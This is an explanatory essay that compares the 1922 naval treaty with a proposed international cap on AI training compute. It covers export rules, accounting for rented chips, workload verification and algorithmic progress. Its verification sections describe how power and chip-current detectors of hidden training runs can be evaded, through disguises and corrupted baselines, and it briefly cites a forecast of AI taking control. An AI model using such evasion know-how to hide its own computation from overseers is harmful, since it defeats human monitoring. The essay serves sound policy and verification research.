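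The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres that already served customers covered by the rule have a 90-day grace period, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 16 November incorrectly said the rule had taken effect immediately, and Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) incorrectly said it would do so in 90 days.

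The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, these would take 15 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than four years to reach 10^26. The rule adds together chips in linked data centres, which share work over a network. A Chinese developer might rent slightly less than the threshold at each of several unlinked sites, but using them for one training run would be harder.

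The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre that served local customers later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold, the new use can require a licence. The naval treaty similarly restricted changes of use. It limited preparations to arm merchant ships and barred navies from turning ships marked for scrapping back into warships, except for certain aircraft carriers.

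The naval clauses bound all five powers equally, whereas the American rule is a unilateral restriction on China. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule shows that a government can define rented compute in law, but not that a rival would agree to the definition.

### Whose allowance rented compute uses

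Suppose a Chinese developer rents 100,000 American-designed chips in Malaysia from a Singaporean company. If a treaty capped each country's total compute, the parties could count the chips toward Malaysia's, Singapore's or China's total.

A US regulation of January 2025, which BIS has since rescinded, did some of this accounting. It counted most licensed chips against an allocation for the country that hosted them, though certain approved companies had their own allocations instead, as BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* explains. Counting chips against the host country's allowance is the easiest method to check, because the buildings and chips are there. But it would let China train models on other countries' allowances, and Malaysia would use up its own on models it did not control.

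Counting rented chips against the customer's country fits the purpose of a cap better, because that is usually where the finished model goes. The amounts are large enough to affect a ratio. Chinese firms have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to an estimate in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) that predates the new rule. If chips inside China make up 10 per cent of a world total of 37 million, the rented million would raise China's total by more than a quarter. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute. Rhodium Group projects that enforcement against both, together with an end to licensed H200 sales, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold, which amounts to halving the compute available to Chinese firms.

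A limit on the size of each training run avoids having to choose which government a run counts against. The treaty's Article V forbade any capital ship above 35,000 tons "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a signatory. An agreement could similarly forbid oversized runs by, for or within the jurisdiction of any party. Several governments might then be responsible for the same run. That overlap is harmless under a prohibition, but a limit on each government's total would count the same chips more than once.

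Counting by user requires records from the companies that rent out the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own, but its figures are estimates. A cloud provider knows which account rented which chips, for how long, and who paid. If one customer rented 5,000 H100s for 60 days, it could have performed at most about 5 × 10^25 8-bit operations on them. The provider's records could therefore prove that this account did not do a training run of 10^26 operations, without revealing anything about the model.

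They could not prove that the same developer had no other accounts. The name on a contract is also not always the real customer's. Megaspeed was legally a Singapore company, but reporters who visited its office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of its directors were based in China. Alibaba had reportedly lent it money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. A test based on headquarters or a parent company could miss such an arrangement. Each party could also require its own developers to declare what they rent abroad, so that others could check the declarations against the hosts' records. As with the Malaysian customs figures, a mismatch would show where to look, but a developer and a provider that colluded could make their figures agree.

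### Gathering chips into declared sites

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would simplify much of this accounting by requiring the parties to find existing AI chips, bring them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place. Ownership would matter less, because inspectors would monitor a rented cluster like any other.

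Finding the existing chips would be the hard part. Domestic police and intelligence agencies would trace sales, require owners to report their chips, monitor power use and encourage whistleblowers. The draft also provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to places where one party suspects another has hidden chips. A government acting alone could trace sales and collect intelligence on a rival, but it could not enter the buildings of the rival's companies or compel those companies to report their chips.

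Small groups of chips would remain a weakness. A party could spread the equivalent of 10,000 H100s among 625 legal groups of 16 for about $310 million in 2025 prices. The draft's limits would make a forbidden run impractically slow on any one group, but a developer might try to connect many groups over the internet. In Baker and colleagues' account, verification must therefore rule out scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

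The draft would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the monitored chips, because Scher and colleagues doubt that remote methods are reliable enough yet. They want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would reduce the need for inspections. Until those exist, consolidating the chips would require far more access than any signatory granted in 1922, when a navy did not have to let foreign officers watch it scrap a ship.

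## Telling a training run from other uses of the same chips

A government could count every chip its rival owned and still not know what they were computing. Battleships were only for fighting, but the same AI chips can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, with no change in how the building looks. A cap on training compute therefore needs workload verification, which means checking what chips are computing rather than how many exist, unless the parties are willing to limit the chips themselves, which would also restrict every other use.

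Besides training, companies use the chips for inference, which means running finished models. Some inference serves customers, and some is internal, as when a model writes code for the company's researchers. Companies also run many small experiments to find better training methods. Switching from one kind of work to another mostly requires loading different software. The example cluster of 100,000 chips could finish its 90-day training run and start serving customers the next day.

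### What the power supply reveals

From outside, an observer can estimate how much electricity a data centre can use and tell from its heat whether it is running. Neither measurement distinguishes training from inference, since both uses can keep the chips busy. The two differ in how their power draw varies from second to second. In a large training run, the chips all compute at once, drawing a lot of power, and then draw less while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no regular cycle like this, because the system adds and drops requests at every step.

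Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a site's electricity supply could detect the beat. They had no recordings from a real site with many chips, so they simulated one. Their program tracks the beat as its speed changes, which happens because one overheated chip or congested link can delay all the others. When the operator was not trying to hide, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

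Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the program on short samples. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. At that rate, a run that normally needs 10^26 FLOP would need 1.9 to 3.7 × 10^26, and a rival might be counting the chips used for it.

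Training may be harder to detect in a real data centre than in a simulated one. The program detects any regular cycle in power use, so other equipment with a similar cycle would also trigger it. The meter has to be on the site's power supply, because a satellite image captures only a single moment and a monthly electricity bill averages out the cycle. A foreign government would therefore need the host's permission to install the meter, or help from somebody who already had access.

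### Enough to reassure but not to endanger

States rarely agree to limit arms, even when an agreement would save them money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off in monitoring. Each party must see enough to be confident that the other is complying, but a party that sees too much may learn how to attack or out-build the other, which gives it a reason to break the agreement itself.

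In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future rewards, the watched state can be trusted to comply if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, S is what the agreement saves the two sides together, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheat expects to lose when the agreement collapses, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

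Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the agreement saves 5, success is worth 30, and an attempt costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. The watching state must then detect at least a third of failed attempts. If success were worth 60, it would have to detect all of them. A party that expected a single training run to give its rival a decisive advantage would therefore demand very close monitoring.

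When a state's own intelligence is good enough, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, without inspections. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the watched state admits inspectors or hands over information. If one side needs more openness for reassurance than the other can safely allow, they will make no deal.

Coe and Vaynman class the naval treaties as closed deals. In 1932 the British Admiralty wrote that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. It was right about the number but too confident about the guns, as the later misjudgement of *Yamato* showed. A rival could still count hulls without learning what was inside them, so the most important limit did not require anyone to give up secrets.

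The secrets governments wanted to protect were often weaknesses. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would find some British stocks of war material at "a dangerously low level", and a cabinet committee heard that inspections would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. American officials worried about what Japan might learn of the defences of the Philippines. Limits on air forces failed for a related reason. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and governments thought that only inspections could detect the switch. Training compute is more like air power than battleships in this respect, because the same chips can be used for training runs or for other work.

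In a data centre, evidence of compliance is hard to separate from trade secrets. A log detailed enough to show what the chips were training could also reveal how the developer trains its models, what data it uses and who its customers are. A thief who copied the model's parameters would have the finished product. By contrast, an American attaché who visited Sasebo as a guest of the Japanese navy could learn how it built a destroyer, but the United States would still have had to build its own.

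Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous for a country where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. That suggests American data centres would be easier to open to inspectors than Chinese ones, though any site also used by the armed forces holds more secrets.

### Dual use and the "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so they compare 24 military technologies on two other properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might come across.

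| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow range of sites | Drones and cyber weapons: the "dead zone", with almost no agreements |

A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but the same shipyards build both, so an inspector checking on one could learn about the other. This helps explain why the powers that signed the 1922 treaty settled for observing from outside.

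By these tests, a limit on what AI chips compute belongs in the dead zone. Training and inference can use identical hardware, a company can switch between them quickly, and much of the economy uses the results. A limit on large clusters does better on these tests because a building with that much power and cooling stands out. A compute cap also avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe because it applies to both civilian and military training runs.

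Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states agree. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead adversaries that expected deception to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

### Better analysis and what it gives away

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that better instruments can make the trade-off worse. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and allow monitoring of it. AI can help analysts find an undeclared run in the resulting records, but it can also help them infer things the records were never meant to show. If the parties respond by sharing less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

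The repeating pattern in power use that a meter detects during training varies with the size of the model, the hardware and how the developer divides the work. A recording good enough to prove that training is taking place might therefore also reveal something about the model.

Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. That year's treaty left out underground tests. Parties to a compute cap could face a similar argument over false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set their program to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for a full day of readings. At that rate, meters at 100 sites would raise about 36 false alarms a year, far more than seven inspections could resolve.

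However, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 suggests that careful design can break the cycle. The United States first proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it could not safely accept them itself. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that replaced them at one missile factory. It showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. A data centre would need an equivalent device that reports only whether a training run exceeds the cap. Each side would have to trust that the device was accurate and revealed nothing more.

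### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm both that declared work is what its owner says it is and that no undeclared work is taking place. The paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and proposes six largely independent verification methods, or layers. In principle, each could verify compliance by itself, so verification could continue if one failed.

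| Layer | What it would do | Access it needs | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep a log of each chip's work for confidential analysis | Chips that both sides trust | Some features common, but severe security problems remain |
| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with declared work | Jointly vetted devices in the data centre | Unproven; the strongest versions need new hardware |
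| Analogue sensors and recomputation | Rerun samples of work and check the total against measurements such as power | Sensors on site and a separate trusted cluster | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately | Protection for staff, even from their own state | Ready to start; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | A right to question them | Simple and precedented; effectiveness unclear |
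| National intelligence | Collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | No consent needed | In use; effectiveness unclear |

Only the last layer resembles what the naval powers did. Baker and colleagues expect that determined parties could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance sooner, but a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. A large training project involves many people, which makes a report more likely, but a government may still keep them quiet by threatening them and their families.

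**Chip records.** A chip with "secure boot" starts only software that carries an approved digital signature. "Confidential computing" keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the chip and can produce a signed statement of what software ran. Together, these features could create a log that the owner cannot secretly alter. This layer would give the most detailed view and perhaps the smallest margin of error. But inspectors would first have to establish that a finished chip matches its published design, with nothing hidden in the circuits, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. The leading manufacturers would then have to adopt the trusted design.

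A network tap on the cables between chips could record the traffic they exchange, for comparison with what the declared work should produce. Installing one may not require replacing the chips, so taps suit existing data centres. There is not yet a proven way to analyse the traffic to show that the cluster ran only the declared work. The traffic is also highly sensitive, so both sides would have to examine the device closely before either allowed it into its data centres.

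### Recomputing a sample

Checking declared training by repeating all of it would double the computing needed, so inspectors would repeat a random sample. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, along with the code and data used between copies. It immediately gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short number that would change if anyone altered the file. The inspectors later choose some intervals at random. For each one, a small cluster guarded by both sides starts from the saved copy, repeats the training and compares the result with the next copy. Ideally, only the outcome of this comparison leaves the cluster, not the model or data.

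If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is roughly

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a run has 100,000 intervals. If 1 per cent are false, repeating 300 of them gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one and takes 0.3 per cent of the original computation. If 0.1 per cent are false, they need to repeat about 3,000 for the same chance. A repeated result may also differ slightly from an honest original, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The inspectors therefore have to control that order or allow for small differences.

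A perfect match proves that the declared work took place, but not that the same chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to rule out unexplained chip time. They would have to know how efficiently the chips could have run the declared work, which Baker and colleagues also count as an open problem. An error of five percentage points in the 100,000-chip cluster's utilisation over 90 days would leave about 4 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, four times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

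Sensors on individual chips could narrow that gap. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe round a power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. A program was fitted to recordings of permitted activity, from idling to generating text, and flagged anything different. Although it was given no examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day-long test, it also detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

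This is better than earlier programs that learned from examples of training. According to Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent accuracy and Rahman and Tajdari 98 per cent, but both did much worse against some disguises they had not prepared for. Another weakness of Kimpson's method is that it needs a complete and honest recording of permitted work, made on the operator's own chips. An incomplete recording causes constant alarms, so inspectors at least know that something is wrong, but if the operator has corrupted the recording, the program can miss training without raising an alarm. Running known training as a test exposes some, but not all, of these failures.

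The experiment was also very small, with one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would give inspectors more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to watch a sample of chips, or respond only when many chips raised alarms at once.

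### From prototypes to a working system

Perrigo's August 2026 TIME article, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026), introduced a small group of engineers trying to build this kind of technology. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could gather evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to their parameters, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Amodo, the engineering firm that hosted the chip for Kimpson's test, wants many more teams to develop competing designs. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also calls for a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the designs, with the authority to publish failures as well as successes. A red team would be especially useful here because the people who build a detector usually also choose the disguises they test it against.

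None of this is ready to enforce a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Outside observation is better suited to checking a crude rule like a shutdown than to identifying workloads, since a site that has been shut down should not give off heat. But a shutdown would also end the other services that the same chips provide, and verification technology could allow those to resume.

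A complete ban on training may be easier to verify than a cap. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which checks that chips run only permitted models, from training verification, which checks that a permitted run stays within limits such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui thinks training verification is arguably harder. Some researchers would therefore start with inference-only verification. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into that, because only training verification would let some training continue. The parties to a compute cap would need training verification from the start.

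### Auditing how a company divides its compute

A less exact approach is to check what share of a company's compute goes to each kind of work. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed rationing these shares, and in November it followed up with a plan for auditing them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors must confirm how the compute they can see is divided and establish that the company has no other compute.

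Lifland argues that almost any plan for slowing AI needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on unmonitored chips. The argument also applies to rules that do not mention compute. If a company promises to wait before using a new model for its own research, as Anthropic has, an auditor must know that none of the company's chips is running the model for that purpose to confirm that the company is waiting.

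Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe four steps:

1. The company logs every job, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and details such as the code, data or model.
2. AI systems and human reviewers decide whether each job contributed to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able. The company converts the time on different chips into a common unit.
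3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classed as something else.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. Under a restriction, the share for research falls to 19 per cent and the share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent. The chips stay in use, and the company can still earn money from them.

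The classification is the weakest part. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that a crisp definition is hard. A research team that wants its project to continue has a reason to describe it favourably. The remaining risks they list include deceptive executives and conspiracies hidden from a company's leaders. They want false reports to carry legal liability, so that chief executives have a reason to investigate their own companies.

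They judge the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown that companies wanted to evade, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 21 per cent, which would still be a large cut from 64 per cent. The same error is much too large for policing individual runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, 6 per cent of a year's work on the 100,000-chip cluster is about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 76 times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

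In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", by which they mean a rapid acceleration as AI systems improve their successors, by a year. They think the delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use the year to put a more lasting agreement in place. They published the proposal only weeks before the cap would start, and companies would first have to build the logging systems and admit auditors. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

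A domestic auditor's report would not by itself satisfy a rival government. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a party had complied. But it would have to keep both governments' spies off its staff. In the 1990s the CIA penetrated the United Nations teams looking for banned weapons in Iraq, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors partly for that reason, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons that he no longer had.

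## Progress inside a fixed cap

AI models could keep improving even if every party obeyed a cap on training compute and every rival could confirm it. Similarly, after 1922 the five naval powers largely respected their limits on the number of battleships but competed in the ships and equipment that the treaty did not limit.

### The cruiser race

Before the treaty, most new cruisers displaced between 4,000 and 7,500 tons and carried guns of about 6 inches. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and a navy that built smaller cruisers risked meeting opponents that could outrange them. From 1922 to 1929 the five powers laid down 45 cruisers with guns of about 8 inches.

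| Power | Laid down 1922–29 | Limit agreed at London in 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (with Australia) | 15 | 15 |
| Japan | 12 | 12 |
| United States | 8 | 18 |
| France | 6 | None |
| Italy | 4 | None |

Designers aimed for the 10,000-ton limit in all but six of these ships. Several, including *Myōkō*, were well over it, while the first American ships were roughly 900 tons under.

A ceiling on each training run could become a target in the same way. Developers who now train models of many sizes would have a reason to make every important run as large as the rules allowed.

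### From Geneva to London

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit the smaller ships. France and Italy declined, and Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. Britain wanted about 70, most of them small, to guard its trade routes. The United States had few overseas bases and wanted large, long-range cruisers, so it proposed a lower total tonnage that each navy could divide among its cruisers as it liked.

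The Geneva talks collapsed, and in February 1929 Congress authorised 15 more heavy cruisers. But Fanning (1995) argues in *Peace and Disarmament* that the failure of the talks helped prepare the way for the London agreement three years after them.

The London treaty of April 1930, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed many of the gaps. It limited submarines to 2,000 tons each, with a few exceptions, and required navies to declare the dimensions of new cruisers, destroyers and submarines within a month of laying them down and again on completion. The United States, Britain and Japan, but not France and Italy, also accepted limits on their total tonnage in each type. Japan got 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Its total across these types was 367,050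 tons to the Americans' 526,200, just under the 70 per cent it had wanted for battleships in 1921. According to Fanning, American naval experts at Washington had hoped for twice Japan's strength in cruisers.

The new treaty had exemptions of its own, and navies designed ships to fit them. It did not limit warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan designed the torpedo boat *Tomozuru*, which capsized in 1934, to weigh less than that. It also exempted ships of up to 2,000 tons if they carried no torpedoes, could go no faster than 20 knots and had at most four guns above 3 inches, none larger than 6.1 inches. The American gunboats *Erie* and *Charleston* displaced 2,000 tons, had a top speed of 20 knots and carried four 6-inch guns.

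The negotiators caught one such design before the ship was finished. The Washington treaty had defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned *Ryūjō*, a carrier of about 8,000 tons. The London treaty removed that minimum, which brought *Ryūjō* under Japan's carrier limit.

### Rebuilt battleships and new aircraft

A battleship could gain speed and gun range without taking up more of its navy's tonnage allowance. The London treaty stopped the United States, Britain and Japan from laying down replacement battleships until the end of 1936, so they could improve their battle fleets only by rebuilding old ships. The Washington treaty's limits on rebuilding covered guns, armour and added weight, but not engines. Japan lengthened the *Kongō*-class battlecruisers and gave them new machinery, which raised their speed to about 30 knots. Italy's rebuilding of *Conte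 di Cavour* and *Giulio Cesare* raised their speed from about 21 knots to about 27. Britain altered *Warspite*'s turrets so that the guns could elevate to 30 degrees instead of 20, which extended their range from about 24,000 yards to about 29,000.

Aircraft made battleships far less valuable. Fanning notes that by 1921 the American airman Billy Mitchell had shown that bombers could sink an old German battleship. In an exercise in January 1929, aircraft from the carrier *Saratoga* made a mock raid on the Panama Canal, and the umpires ruled that they had destroyed its locks. In December 1941, Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor from more than 200 miles away, while the guns of *Yamato*, the most powerful battleship ever built, had a range of only about 25 miles.

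Battleship tonnage had less military value than in 1922, while carrier tonnage had more. The treaty's negotiators had already limited the effect of this shift by capping carrier tonnage too, in the same 5:5:3 ratio for the three largest navies. A cap on training compute alone would leave other uses of AI chips unlimited.

The naval powers cared mainly about relative strength. If every navy's battleships gained five knots, the 5:5:3 tonnage ratio would mean much the same. A compute cap is meant to limit what AI models can do, so better methods undermine it even if every party has them.

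### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress includes better training data as well as better model designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual way to account for it, which is to multiply the compute a developer uses by the gain in efficiency. The result is the effective compute:

E = C × g^t

where C is the training compute, g is the factor by which methods improve each year, and t is the number of years since the starting date. If methods improve threefold a year, a fixed cap allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much effective compute after three years. A run at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would then be as good as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP on the day of signing.

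The threefold figure is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, before developers put much effort into the later stages of training. Newer estimates are higher and vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models with earlier ones that they matched using less compute. It found a median of about 10, with individual cases from 2 to 400, but calls the method "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16 or 60 from the same data, depending on how it averages them, and projects about 20 for the following year. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

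| Yearly improvement, g | Effective compute after 3 years, as a multiple of the cap | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 8 | 6.6 years |
| 3 (the 2024 study) | 27 | 4.2 years |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1,000 | 2 years |
| 20 (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*) | 8,000 | 1.5 years |
| 50 (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 125,000 | 1.2 years |

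The data behind these numbers are poor. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and a few unusual models can distort a trend. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Naively, that implies improvement by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. The uncertainty about g matters far more to a long-lived cap than the 30 per cent error the European Commission accepts in counting operations.

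Most of the estimates measure how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that somebody else has already reached, and part of the saving comes from copying. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of its parent model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. As Epoch AI points out, copying cannot take a developer beyond the strongest existing model. If everyone obeyed a cap, progress at the frontier would therefore probably be slower than the highest estimates in the table. But parties could still copy models that predate the agreement or come from countries outside it. Lifland and colleagues expect that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who would have weaker models to copy.

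### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The figures suggest the pace has changed. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

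Negotiators who set a fixed cap at the end of 2025 and extrapolated from past progress would have expected an improvement of 0.156 to take seven years. OpenAI's models are now improving by that much in one year. How much of this a cap would have prevented depends on how much came from larger training runs rather than better methods, because the cap would have stopped only the larger runs.

One explanation for the steep fall supports the cap. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used much more compute. If so, the fall comes partly from clearing a backlog, which OpenAI can do only once. A cap would have prevented the larger runs, though not the research.

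Evidence from Anthropic points more towards methods. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up is shaky, since it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

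If AI systems speed up research, g will rise and the formula will underestimate effective compute. For example, if methods improve threefold in the first year of an agreement, sixfold in the second and twelvefold in the third, effective compute grows 216-fold, while the formula with g fixed at three gives 27-fold. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027.

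### Gains outside pretraining

For most of the period before 2026, little of OpenAI's progress showed in pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which a cap would cover only if its definition of training compute included it. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more from reinforcement learning, much as the limit on battleships pushed navies to build heavy cruisers.

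Models can also do better by computing for longer during use, for example by working through a problem in many written steps before answering. Counts of training operations do not include this extra computation. Epoch AI's table of estimates lists a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on difficult science and mathematics tests for early reasoning models, which work this way after extra reinforcement learning. Ordinary progress, at threefold a year, would take about two years to match that.

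It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from computation at the time of use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers expanded reinforcement learning, inference and written reasoning within a few months of each other. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, but that test may have given models little chance to benefit from the new training, since it allowed only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

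### How far better methods depend on compute

Supporters of a cap can reply that it might also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for experiments and some discoveries help only in large training runs.

The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, and found that most of these innovations each cut the compute needed by less than half. The main exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

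Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the scale of large models in 2023. Of the gain they could account for, 88 per cent (on a logarithmic scale) came from the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Both help more as training runs grow. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may therefore have come from a few old ideas that became more valuable as compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without more compute.

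Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extrapolate to 10^23, 100,000 times as much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also guesses that the effect on current research is small. AI companies probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old, and training runs do not grow much in that time, so most of the improvement they measure would hold at a fixed scale.

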